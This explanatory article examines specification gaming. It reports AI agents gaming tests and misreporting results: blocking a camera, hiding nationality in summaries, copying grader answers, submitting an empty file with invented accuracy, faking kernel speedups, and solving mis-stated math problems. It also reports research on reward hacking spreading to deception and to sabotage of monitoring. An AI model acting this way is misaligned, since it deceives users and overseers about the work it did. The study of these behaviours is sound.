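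One MONA experiment uses a small grid with two boxes, where an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. Each box in the hole adds 1 point, each step subtracts 0.01, and a camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. If the agent blocks the camera with one box, it can push both in. Suppose the intended route takes 10 steps and the route that blocks the camera takes 30. They then score 0.90 and 1.70, so ordinary training teaches the agent to block the camera. Under MONA, blocking the camera brings no immediate reward and little approval, so the agent doesn't learn to do it.

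In another experiment, a language model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected them from the summaries alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English applicant's with suspicion. With MONA, it scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

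In the remaining experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it wrote tests that were correct but too easy. With MONA, it received less of the measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, more thorough tests.

MONA depends on limits on what the overseer can base approval on. In the loan task, when the researchers based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the hidden signals came back because they improved those decisions. MONA also can't prevent a hack that takes only one step, such as a flattering answer that a user rates highly.

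Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that Move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA. Suppose that in 2016 a professional overseer gave AlphaGo a 50 percent chance of winning after a conventional move and 45 percent after the shoulder hit, but the true chance after the shoulder hit was 55 percent. Ordinary training would gradually favour the shoulder hit because it won more often. MONA would instead reward moves according to the overseer's estimates, so the agent would learn the conventional move.

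A better-informed overseer would reduce this drawback. Farquhar and colleagues suggest consulting a prediction market or a team of researchers, and in Go the overseer could consult another program. But a program can be confidently wrong. KataGo would have approved the moves it used to build the rings it later lost. Letting each game play out and approving whatever won would avoid that mistake, but it would turn MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

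MONA isn't worth using for Go, because the rules specify the goal and winning is enough to show that a strange strategy works. Where the reward may be flawed, a high score could come from a discovery or from an exploit, and people may be unable to tell which. MONA prevents some of the exploits but also rules out some of the discoveries. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended closer monitoring instead of MONA for the systems of the day, because the harm those systems could do was still limited.

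What MONA excludes also changes as people learn. A professional today might well approve of a shoulder hit on the fifth line after studying games in which programs played it. But even top players still don't understand some of the moves that Go programs make, and an agent trained on those players' approval would have little reason to learn those moves.

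## Coding agents that pass the tests without doing the task

The rules of Go determine who has won, and human players use the same rules. Someone who asks an AI model to write software usually has only automated tests to judge the result, and a model can often pass them without writing what the person wanted. Coding agents, which are models that can run commands and edit files, can sometimes also change the tests or look up the answers.

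### Agents that tamper with the scoring

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported several clear cases of coding agents cheating in 2025. NIST, the US government's standards institute, describes some in which agents modified the tests or the scoring code, or obtained an existing solution that the evaluators used to check the agents' work. METR found such cases by running simple automated monitors over the models' written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) attributes the cheating to misalignment, because the models knew that users didn't want it and cheated anyway.

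According to METR figures that Rogero reproduces, OpenAI's model o3 cheated in 80 percent of its attempts at one task. The rate stayed at 80 percent when METR added "Please do not cheat" to the prompt, and rose to 95 percent when METR asked for only the methods that the task's designer had probably intended. It fell to 70 percent when METR asked the model not to "reward hack", and also when METR told it that Alzheimer's researchers would rely on the result. All these rates are multiples of 5 percent, so METR may have run as few as 20 attempts per prompt, and the differences between prompts could be chance. But o3 cheated most of the time even after a plain request not to, so it had not simply misunderstood the task.

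*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives two equally clear examples. In one, o3 had to search a large log file for certain entries, which takes about eight commands if done properly. It found a file of precomputed answers that belonged to the grading program and copied them using two commands. In the other, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. It read the program that would check its submission, found that the program never opened the model, and submitted an empty file along with invented accuracy figures.

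DeepSeek-R1-Zero's written reasoning described submitting an empty file as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". Thaman found some explicit rationale in 72 percent of hacking episodes, and the models often presented the exploit as ordinary problem-solving. A model's own description can therefore be good evidence of gaming, but a harmless-sounding description doesn't show that the solution is legitimate. When an OpenAI model wrote "Let's hack" during training, it left little to dispute.

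### How often agents cheated in 2026

Thaman tested 13 models, and the share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Rogero reports a much higher rate from 2026. METR saw Claude Opus 4.6 try to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts on an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. In records of real coding sessions, the research group Transluce found many cases of agents overstating their success or weakening checks on their work, and rated nearly 2 percent as severe. These figures can't be used to rank models because the tasks and the definitions of cheating differ. Findings also differ on whether more capable models cheat more.

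There is better evidence that reinforcement learning makes cheating more common. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share the same initial training, but R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning. On Thaman's tasks, V3 cheated in 0.6 percent of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9 percent. Their later training also differed in other ways, so this comparison alone can't isolate the cause. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning, and in every pair the later model gamed its tasks more, by 32 to 170 percent. The rate rose by an average of 301 percent in their coding settings and 43 percent in the others. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, since the earlier models had trouble getting far enough in the more complicated settings to cheat.

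When Thaman removed the folder of precomputed answers, o3 searched the log properly. Closing such loopholes across the benchmark cut the exploit rate by 87.7 percent, from roughly 6.5 percent of runs to 0.8 percent, and the agents still completed as many tasks. But models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, perhaps because an honest solution was harder to find.

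### Tasks whose answer never changes

The disputed cases are mostly about speed. A graphics chip, or GPU, performs many calculations at once, and a kernel is a small program that runs on it. Faster kernels make AI cheaper to train and run, and METR estimates that optimized ones save at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year worldwide. KernelBench, a benchmark from Stanford, gives an agent a program written with PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, and asks for a faster program with the same outputs. The score is the speedup,

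speedup = running time of the original ÷ running time of the new program.

Some of the original programs produce the same output whatever data they receive. One, Task 23 of the benchmark's second level, starts with a convolution, a compute-intensive step that slides a small grid of weights across the data. It then applies group normalization, which subtracts a group's average from each value in the group and divides the results by the group's spread. Finally, it averages everything. If a group contains 2, 4, 6 and 8, subtracting the average of 5 leaves −3, −1, 1 and 3, which average zero. Dividing by the spread doesn't change that average, so the program always outputs zero and the convolution is unnecessary.

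*2.23. 3D Convolution with Group Normalization Mean*, a public log of one agent's attempts at this task, shows the agent noticing this. The agent skipped the convolution, filled the output with zeros and got a speedup of almost 52x. In its reasoning, it called this "an optimal approach".

A good argument for that description is that the new program returns what the original returns, but faster, which is what the task required. Compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, routinely replace a calculation with its result when the result can't vary. A company that really used this program would want to know that it didn't need to keep running it.

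But no company would run it, because nobody needs a convolution to produce zeros. The benchmark is meant to measure how well agents write fast kernels, and an agent that fills memory with zeros has not shown that it can write a fast convolution. A speedup of 52 on this task also inflates the agent's average on the whole benchmark. Both arguments are correct, but they answer different questions, so whether the zeros are a hack depends on whether the goal was to get the output or to measure skill.

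Part of the dispute can be settled without choosing between those purposes, by asking how far the shortcut stays correct. Audits of KernelBench found several kinds of constant output, and they differ in this respect. Two of them use softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1:

softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) ÷ [exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ)].

The n fractions that softmax produces from a list of n numbers always average 1/n, and the softmax of a single number is always 1. Another calculation uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

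| Calculation | Constant output | When the shortcut fails |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax of a single number | 1 | Never |
| Average of the softmax of n numbers | 1/n | Never |
| Average after group normalization | 0 | When training changes the normalization settings |
| ReLU of x − 2 | 0 | When an input is greater than 2 |

Group normalization adds an adjustable bias to each value. The bias is zero before training, but if training raised it to 0.5 throughout, the average would be 0.5, and a program that returned zero would be wrong. The agent's reasoning mentions the "default group norm bias", so the agent had identified this condition. The ReLU shortcut is weaker still, because it works only when the inputs are small random values like those in the tests, as *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) points out, and it would soon give wrong answers on other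 data.

The softmax shortcuts are mathematically sound, while the ReLU shortcut is much closer to memorizing the test. The group normalization shortcut falls in between because it is correct for the program exactly as written, but people normally train a neural network before relying on it.

Benchmark maintainers mostly repaired the tasks without deciding whether the agents had gamed them. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) describes filters that removed 45 of 250 tasks, including those that reduce to a constant. The benchmark's creators kept some of the tasks that METR had removed. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* explains that they kept unusual or redundant operations if these reflect standard real-world use, and rewrote others, such as a softmax that produced only 1s. They had originally included these sequences of operations to add complexity,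 but found that they did not help measure kernel quality.

### A speedup that one team celebrated and another called cheating

For one KernelBench task, two research teams published much the same shortcut and judged it in opposite ways. The task multiplies a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one. A diagonal matrix is a square table of numbers that are all zero except along the diagonal, so multiplying by it only rescales each row of the other matrix:

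row i of the result = aᵢ × row i of B.

The original program builds the full N × N table, including the zeros, and multiplies it by the N × M matrix B, which takes N²M multiplications. Rescaling the rows of B instead takes NM. If N and M are both 1,000, that is a million multiplications instead of a billion.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, used reinforcement learning to train a model to write faster kernels. They present this shortcut as an achievement, with a 64x speedup. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, got a 51x speedup from the same idea, but they presented their program as an example of a "cheating" kernel because the original program is needlessly slow.

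"Cheating" seems the wrong word for the program. It gives the right product for any diagonal matrix and any B, and an engineer who made the change at work would deserve praise. But Lange and colleagues fairly object that a speedup of 51 over a wasteful program is weak evidence of how the agent would do against competent code, just as beating KataGo with a trick was weak evidence of the adversary's general strength at Go. Such cases can greatly distort averages. Li and colleagues report an average speedup of 3.12 across the benchmark but a median of 1.42. When Lange and colleagues excluded every task they considered contaminated, the average speedup of their own system fell from 3.13 to 1.49.

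Sakana AI, where Lange and colleagues work, had earlier released a system for writing kernels called the AI CUDA Engineer. Its public leaderboard listed a 128x speedup on Task 23, whose answer is always zero, with a running time of 0.01 milliseconds. Reading the task's input from memory should take about 0.0075 milliseconds on an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, so the program had very little time left for a convolution. The company's researchers later listed this task as compromised.

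Another objection to the diagonal shortcut is that it is written in PyTorch rather than CUDA, Nvidia's language for writing kernels. Many people expect a kernel-writing benchmark to test whether a model can write CUDA. *CudaForge* (2025) points out that nine of CUDA-L1's ten largest speedups, including the one for the diagonal matrix, contain no custom CUDA kernel and rely on PyTorch's ready-made functions. The Stanford lab lists this as a common form of reward hacking because it sidesteps the challenge, but METR allowed its agents to use PyTorch. The same code could therefore be legitimate in METR's evaluation and a hack in Stanford's, and a clear rule at the start would settle this disagreement.

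### False clocks and leftover answers

In Li and colleagues' early training runs, 82 of 250 generated programs exploited the way KernelBench measured time. A GPU can run several streams of instructions at once, but the benchmark timed only the main one. If a program moves 9.5 milliseconds of a 10-millisecond job to a second stream, the benchmark may record half a millisecond, a 20-fold speedup, even though the user still waits 10 milliseconds. These programs produced an average speedup of 18-fold, which Li and colleagues called entirely artificial. They changed the timer to wait for every stream to finish.

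Their model also learned to shrink the problem, and to store earlier results and return them when new data arrived at the same memory address. METR found a program that seems to have got its answer by accident. It allocated a block of unused memory and got the one where the original program had just left the correct output. *Kevin* (2025), which describes another model trained to write kernels, mentions the simpler trick of copying the original program and submitting it as new.

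Nobody defends these programs, because their faults are easy to check. A program that reads leftover answers fails when it runs alone, and timing the whole run shows that moving work to another stream saved no time. The diagonal shortcut, by contrast, is still correct and fast when it runs alone on new data and all of its work is timed.

A cruder check is to compare a program's speed with the limits of the hardware. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, and an H100 can do at most about 990 trillion a second in a common 16-bit format, so the multiplication should take at least 0.138 milliseconds. The Stanford lab advises that if a kernel is faster than that, something is wrong. Such a result is worth inspecting, but the check can't distinguish a trick from a discovery. If one of the matrices is diagonal, a program can legitimately beat the limit by doing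 far less arithmetic.

### Rounding, fixed sizes and published answers

Some programs run faster but give slightly different answers. PyTorch normally stores a number in 32 bits, which gives about seven significant digits. A 16-bit format called bf16 keeps only two or three, so one third becomes roughly 0.33398. Modern chips do 16-bit arithmetic much faster, so using lower precision can be reasonable, depending on how much error is acceptable for the intended use.

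KernelBench originally accepted any output within 0.01 of the correct one. If a task's correct outputs were all smaller than that, an agent could pass by always outputting zero. METR removed such tasks. In other tasks, the tolerance allows real trade-offs between accuracy and speed. METR notes that engineers outside benchmarks also check whether a whole model still performs well and trains stably with the new kernel. Those are factual questions, but someone still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for the extra speed.

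*CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a system whose developers tightened their rule on reduced precision while it was running. The benchmark they used allowed lower precision as long as the data types matched and the errors stayed within its tolerances. They decided to count reduced precision only if a program also passed extra tests with unfamiliar sizes and extreme values. Of the new record-setting programs that they checked, 95.9 percent passed and 1.8 percent failed. Turing, an AI company, is stricter and says that a credible speedup must not come from reduced precision at all. It reports that when Meta added hidden inputs and a lower-precision version of the original program to compare against, the best model's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88. A speedup below 1 means that the model's programs were slower on average than the ones they were compared against. Meta made both changes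 together, so one can't tell how much of the earlier gain came from reduced precision.

Programs that work only for certain inputs raise a similar question. One of METR's published solutions, which was about twice as fast as the original, has a comment explaining that it is specialized for columns of 256 numbers. METR's tests always used that size, and METR says that fixed sizes represent some real uses but not all. A company that only processes columns of 256 loses nothing by using it, and others can learn of the limit from the comment. Lange and colleagues classify overfitting to a benchmark's input settings as an exploit, and a program that broke on other sizes would fail the tests in *CompoundingKernel*.

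Special-casing an answer is harder to defend. In two of the settings built by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, a model has to write a program that passes several tests, one of which has a wrong expected output. A correct program fails that test, but the model can pass them all by adding a line that detects the faulty test and returns the wrong output. The researchers count this as gaming, and by default they told the model that it could decline to submit anything. Most users would surely rather hear that a test is wrong. Still, a programmer whose employer insists that every test pass might want that line, and the researchers acknowledge that their settings could contain ambiguities they missed. They reply that in most settings at least one model rarely gamed the task, which suggests that the intended behaviour was clear enough.

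Human programmers routinely look up published solutions. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, inadvertently gave agents access to each project's later history, and some found the official fix there. Rogero reports that the software company Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on a related benchmark. The reviewing model classified 63 percent of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known fix instead of working one out. NIST describes similar findings from the evaluation company Scale AI, whose tests showed models searching the web for benchmark answers. Blocking the site that hosted many of those answers lowered the models' performance by about 15 percent.

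A coding agent that quickly finds the official fix for a bug can be useful to someone with a broken program. In an evaluation, the same action makes the result unreliable, because the agent may be unable to fix bugs that have no published fix. NIST therefore defines cheating in an evaluation as solving a task in a way that violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model broke an explicit rule or should have known better. Such solutions make results a poor guide to performance elsewhere and put models that respect the spirit of the instructions at a disadvantage. NIST treats a model's willingness to ignore that spirit as a separate problem.

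This definition works well when one evaluator has one clear intent. In the diagonal matrix task, Li and colleagues and Lange and colleagues were both evaluators, and they wanted different things.

### How far judges agree

Thaman used fixed rules to detect exploits automatically, then checked 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged ones by hand. The manual review confirmed 47 of the flagged runs. The other three are borderline cases in which the agent listed the contents of a folder with hidden information but never used that information.

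The review found no missed exploits in its sample of 50 unflagged runs, but the sample is small. If 6 percent of all unflagged runs contained exploits, a sample of that size would still contain none about one time in 20. The rules flagged only about 6.5 percent of runs, so the true exploit rate would then be nearly double the reported one.

Models judge less reliably when they have to recognize a hack without fixed rules. Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 inspect programs whose scores had suddenly jumped, and it caught a little over 60 percent of the hacks. Each time, they gave it the three most similar known hacks as examples, which help little when the hack is of a new kind.

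Thaman's manual review and the two-person labelling of Biddulph and Carroll's examples each used a definition that somebody had already chosen. Experts agree much less when they choose their own definitions. METR's filters removed 45 of the 250 KernelBench tasks. Lange and colleagues started from METR's criteria but rejected 88 of the 200 tasks they examined. They added a criterion that the original program must not be inefficient, and used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to judge which programs failed it. About 60 of the 88 tasks failed only that criterion, so most of the additional exclusions depend on one model's opinion of what counts as inefficient code.

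Human review can also reject work for reasons unrelated to cheating. METR had an agent attempt a small set of real software tasks and found that its code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed manual review. An agent can write correct code without cheating and still leave it too untidy or poorly documented to accept. If reviewers counted all such code as gaming, they would confuse agents that lack skill with agents that deceive their users.

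### What permission changes

Stating a rule beforehand would have prevented several of these disputes. METR's agents could use PyTorch because METR explicitly allowed it, and lower precision is fine in a benchmark that permits it. A shortcut may therefore count as a hack only if nobody gave permission for it.

Explicitly forbidding exploits has mixed results. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ruled out the relevant exploit, gaming fell to almost zero in a setting where a model could meet its sales quota by recording invalid sales, but it fell much less in the settings with a faulty test. They warn that such instructions would probably work less well in practice, because users can't list every exploit in advance. Telling models to skip any task they couldn't solve sometimes worked better. With that instruction, the rate at which models made up an answer to an empty task file fell below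 3 percent for every model except Grok, where it fell to 7 percent.

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of models that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. As Rogero recounts, these models became much more likely to do other things that nobody had rewarded, including deceiving people, disrupting monitoring and sabotaging safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

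A different remedy, called inoculation prompting, was more successful. The researchers told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, which reduced the spread of bad behaviour to other settings. Rewarding a trick that passes a test reinforces the trick whether or not the prompt allows it. But when the prompt only asks for a working program, the model is also rewarded for doing something it has reason to think people don't want. Adding that shortcuts are fine means it is rewarded for staying within its instructions instead.

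That explanation is plausible, but Rogero says researchers still don't understand well why the technique works. Rogero also cites April 2026 research by Dubiński and colleagues, who found that common remedies of this kind can hide bad behaviour that reappears in particular contexts. Anthropic's researchers recommend the technique only as one safeguard among several.

The result supports the idea that lack of permission is a real part of what people object to in a hack. Even when the trick, the code and the reward stay the same, the model turns out differently depending on whether it had permission. The objection to unauthorized behaviour therefore has a practical basis, at least for a system that learns from what it does.

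But the experiment measured how models behaved afterwards, so it can't show that a permitted shortcut was a good solution. If Thaman had allowed DeepSeek-R1-Zero to submit an empty file, the submission would have been honest but useless. A developer who allows shortcuts in training, partly to find weak tests, also hasn't agreed to them on behalf of the customers who will later rely on the model's code.

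Asking whether a solution was permitted also doesn't help when nobody foresaw it. KernelBench neither allowed nor forbade returning zeros for Task 23, apparently because its creators hadn't noticed that zero was always the right answer.

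## Mathematical problems solved as written but not as meant

Mathematicians also pose questions without noticing how easy the answer is, but they can check an answer far more thoroughly than engineers can check a kernel. Many now write statements and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Once Lean accepts a proof, there is little point in objecting that the solution doesn't work, and the solution doesn't inconvenience anyone. The main remaining question is whether the formal statement expresses what its author intended.

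One symbol can make a formal statement wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ if a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the Xena blog, gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as well-formed and would accept a one-line disproof of it, which would have no bearing on Fermat's theorem.

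### Problem 124

Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems scattered across his papers. Thomas Bloom launched a website in 2023 to collect them. Quanta Magazine reports that Erdős sometimes stated problems unclearly, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each.

Problem 124 is about adding powers. Choose different whole numbers d₁, …, dᵣ, all at least 3, such that

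1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1.

The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Their powers form three lists, which begin 1, 3, 9, 27, then 1, 4, 16, and 1, 7, 49. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of entries from these lists, with each entry used at most once. For example, 100 = 81 + 3 + 16.

Erdős published two versions of this question. The harder one comes from *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers* (Burr, Erdös and colleagues, 1996). Google DeepMind's Lean statement of it, *Erdős Problem 124*, allows only powers from dᵏ upwards, for some k of at least 1, which excludes the 1s. It also requires that the chosen numbers not all share a common factor, because if they were all even, for example, every sum would be even. In two problem collections from 1997, Erdős asked the question without these restrictions.

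In November 2025, Boris Alexeev applied Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, to the problem, and within hours it had proved the easier version in Lean. That version follows from a known result, Brown's criterion. If an infinite list of increasing whole numbers starts with 1, and no number is more than 1 above the sum of all the earlier ones, then every positive whole number is a sum of entries from the list, each used at most once. This works because if the earlier entries can make everything up to S, a new entry x extends the range to S + x, and no gap appears as long as x is at most S + 1.

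The powers pass this test. Let x be the next power on the combined list. For each base d, the powers smaller than x are 1, d, …, dᵐ⁻¹, where dᵐ is the first power of d that is at least x. They add up to

(dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (x − 1)/(d − 1).

Adding this up over all the bases gives at least (x − 1) × [1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1)], which is at least x − 1. So x is at most 1 more than the sum of the earlier entries, which solves the problem.

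This argument covers every positive whole number, but Erdős asked only about sufficiently large ones, which suggests he had a harder problem in mind. The argument fails if the 1s are excluded. The powers of 3, 4 and 7 then can't make numbers such as 1, 2, 5 and 17, and the question is whether there is a largest number they can't make.

In a Lean community discussion, Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), Bloom judged that the proof was correct and answered a question Erdős had asked in at least one place, but that the question was about as hard as a competition problem. It had been open for nearly 30 years, but Bloom doubted that people had seriously thought about it, and had just written it on the site and moved on. What Erdős meant is a factual question, but he can no longer be asked. Bloom speculated that he might have known the easy argument and miswritten the problem in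 1997. However, the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which Bloom took as weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it.

Google DeepMind's collection of formal statements now lists the two versions separately. In May 2026, it listed a solution to the easier version by Alexeev and Aristotle and no solution to the harder one.

### Problem 728

The website's contributors repaired the wording of another problem, Problem 728, and AI then solved the stricter version. The problem concerns factorials, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The question is, roughly, whether a! × b! can divide n! × k! infinitely often, where k = a + b − n and k grows at least as fast as the logarithm of n.

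If a can equal n, then k equals b, both products are n! × b!, and the division always works. The mathematician Terence Tao describes the original as a poor formulation with some unwanted "trivial" solutions of this general kind. GPT-5.2 Pro proved a tightened version on 4 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) translates the final Lean proof, which also involved Aristotle, into ordinary mathematics.

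The proof uses cases where a = m, b = m + k and n = 2m, so a and b are both around half of n. With m = 5 and k = 2, for example, 10! × 2! is exactly 12 times 5! × 7!. Finding infinitely many such cases with k large enough takes substantial work, although Carl Pomerance soon showed that methods from one of his earlier papers would also have worked.

Sothanaphan calls this the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by AI on its own. Tao adds that the AI solved it "in the spirit of the problem", as the website's community had reconstructed that spirit. I think this is the right way to credit the result, because the community's version is a good guess about what Erdős wanted and a better question than the one he wrote down.

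### Fifty correct answers to the wrong question

Two problems are too few to show how often this happens. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) provide a count in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini, on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia wrote its proofs in ordinary language, not Lean, and a built-in checker marked 212 of them as possibly correct. Human mathematicians set aside 12 as ambiguous and graded the other 200.

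| Grade | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct as written, but not as intended | 50 | 25% |
| Correct and as intended | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the 63 correct answers, 50 solved the problem as written but not as meant. Of the other 13, five were found in the published literature, four were rediscoveries of published solutions, and only four were new. Two of the new answers solved only part of a problem.

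Some of the misread problems were missing a condition, either on the website or in Erdős's own writing. More often, a technical term had two accepted meanings and Aletheia used the wrong one. Bloom's site explains which meanings it uses, but Feng and colleagues didn't include those explanations in the prompt. Much of the 25 percent comes from this omission, so it would be unfair to conclude from that figure that the model tends to look for loopholes.

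An accurate copy of a problem can still leave out something its author intended. Problem 75 asks for an infinite network of points that needs ℵ₁ colours, the smallest uncountable number, if no two connected points may share a colour. In a stronger form, every finite piece of the network must also contain a large set of points with no connections between them. Erdős meant the network to have only ℵ₁ points as well, but he left that out of a 1995 paper, and the website copied the paper accurately. Aletheia's answer used a much bigger network, so it solved the problem as written but not the one Erdős intended. The mathematics was substantial, though the researchers had to repair one step. The team discovered the mismatch only by consulting outside experts.

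The share of a model's correct answers that solve a problem as written but not as meant also depends on how strong the model is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 listed problems are accidentally easy as written, and a model solves 90 of them. If it also solves 1 percent of the other 900, then 90 of its 99 correct answers don't solve the intended problem. If it solves 40 percent of the 900, the share is 90 out of 450, or 20 percent. This share should therefore fall as models improve, even if nobody corrects the problem statements.

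### Checking statements in autumn 2026

Models have improved a great deal since then. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, and withdrew three within a day because of errors (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42 percent came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

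According to the Xena post, people had still not done this systematically by 12 November, although Buzzard had no reason to expect failures. So nobody knows how common misread statements are in this wave. I expect fewer than in the Gemini study, since many of these problems are famous and experts know what they mean. Leech and colleagues point out that the formal statement of one major result, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, is only nine lines long, which leaves little room for rigging.

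Buzzard found a different mismatch in around 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, where the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but anyone who heard that the paper "was checked in Lean" could easily think the check covered the proof of the conjecture.

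The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how well the check can work. Levent Alpöge released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read in a day, but people could confirm what it proved without reading it. Experts had already added a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics (*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, 2025). Volunteers copied that statement into a separate file and used two independent programs to compare it with Alpöge's theorem. Both found an exact match, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which certified the statement and the proof the next day. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) logs a similar comparison for all five main theorems in the release. Because the statement was older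 than the proof, neither Alpöge nor the AI could have altered it to make the problem easier.

This works less well where Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of extra code. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked all the important ones. He considers the proof itself by far the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. That reasoning is sound for a theorem that mathematicians already believed, but it is much weaker for an open problem, because a careless statement can also be what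 makes a proof possible, as problem 124 may illustrate.

Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that formalizing everything as fast as possible would probably do lasting damage. A wrong definition in a shared library could do such damage, because it would change the meaning of every theorem that uses it.

Others now settle the exact statement of a problem before the solver starts. *FrontierMath Erdos*, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives models open problems that Bloom selected, each already stated in Lean. A model must prove either the conjecture or its negation.

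### When a literal answer is a service

If Erdős meant the harder version of problem 124, Aristotle's proof fits the usual definition of specification gaming, since it satisfied the wording without achieving the intended outcome. The proof was still useful to visitors to Bloom's website, who now know which version is easy and can spend their time on the other. One participant in the Zulip Chat Archive discussion observed that Aristotle had increased the density of interesting problems on the list.

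Exposing a mistake is less useful when the mistake is only in the translation of a problem into formal language. The mathematician John Baez notes that Aristotle found a trivial proof for problem 480 by exploiting an error in the formal statement. Whoever maintains that statement would want to know about the error, but the proof provides no information about Erdős's question.

Feng and colleagues had 50 correct solutions that missed the point, and they found that working out why sometimes took considerable effort. A solver could spare people much of this work by reporting that a problem looks suspiciously easy, just as a coding agent can report a faulty test instead of working around it. It is more serious when someone announces a literal answer as the solution to a problem that defeated mathematicians for decades. That person is making a false claim about the difficulty of what was solved,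 and is at fault even if the proof is perfect.

Mathematicians have long accepted one kind of easy answer, a small counterexample to a careless conjecture. Marshall Hall disproved what became Erdős problem 707 with an offhand example in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it. Aletheia's counterexample to problem 397 was very simple, and the problem turned out to be a variant of one from a 2012 Chinese competition, but Feng and colleagues still counted the counterexample as resolving the problem as intended. Such answers are legitimate because they show that the conjecture is false, and a short refutation is easier to check than a long one.

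Problem 123 shows where this custom becomes less useful. Given three whole numbers a, b and c, no two of which share a factor greater than 1, the question is whether every large number is a sum of different products of their powers, none of which divides another. As listed, the problem allows all three to equal 1, in which case the only available product is 1 and the answer is no. Pointing this out would be legitimate, but hardly anyone would call the problem solved. Star Fleet Math, one developer's AI project, contains a proposed proof for a, b and c greater than 1, with the Lean theorem labeled "IntendedStatement".

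A practical way to separate these cases is to ask what the person who posed the problem would do on seeing the answer. Someone who believed the conjecture in problem 397 would have to give it up, while whoever posed problem 123 would add "greater than 1" and pose it again. Erdős might have done either with problem 124.

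## Boston's computed school start times

In December 2017, Boston's public school district announced new start times for most of its schools, then withdrew them 15 days later because thousands of people had objected. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had helped compute the schedule, and the dispute did not involve a bug, a misread question or any cheating. Unlike Erdős, who can no longer be asked what he meant by problem 124, Boston's officials could look at the answer to their own problem and say whether they wanted it.

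### Why schools can't all start at 8:30

In The Regulatory Review's *Defining Equity in Algorithmic Change*, Rutgers law professor Ellen Goodman reports that Boston's school district spent $120 million in 2016 to bus nearly 30,000 students on 650 buses. Most of its 125 public schools started at about 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30 so that one bus could serve up to three schools each morning.

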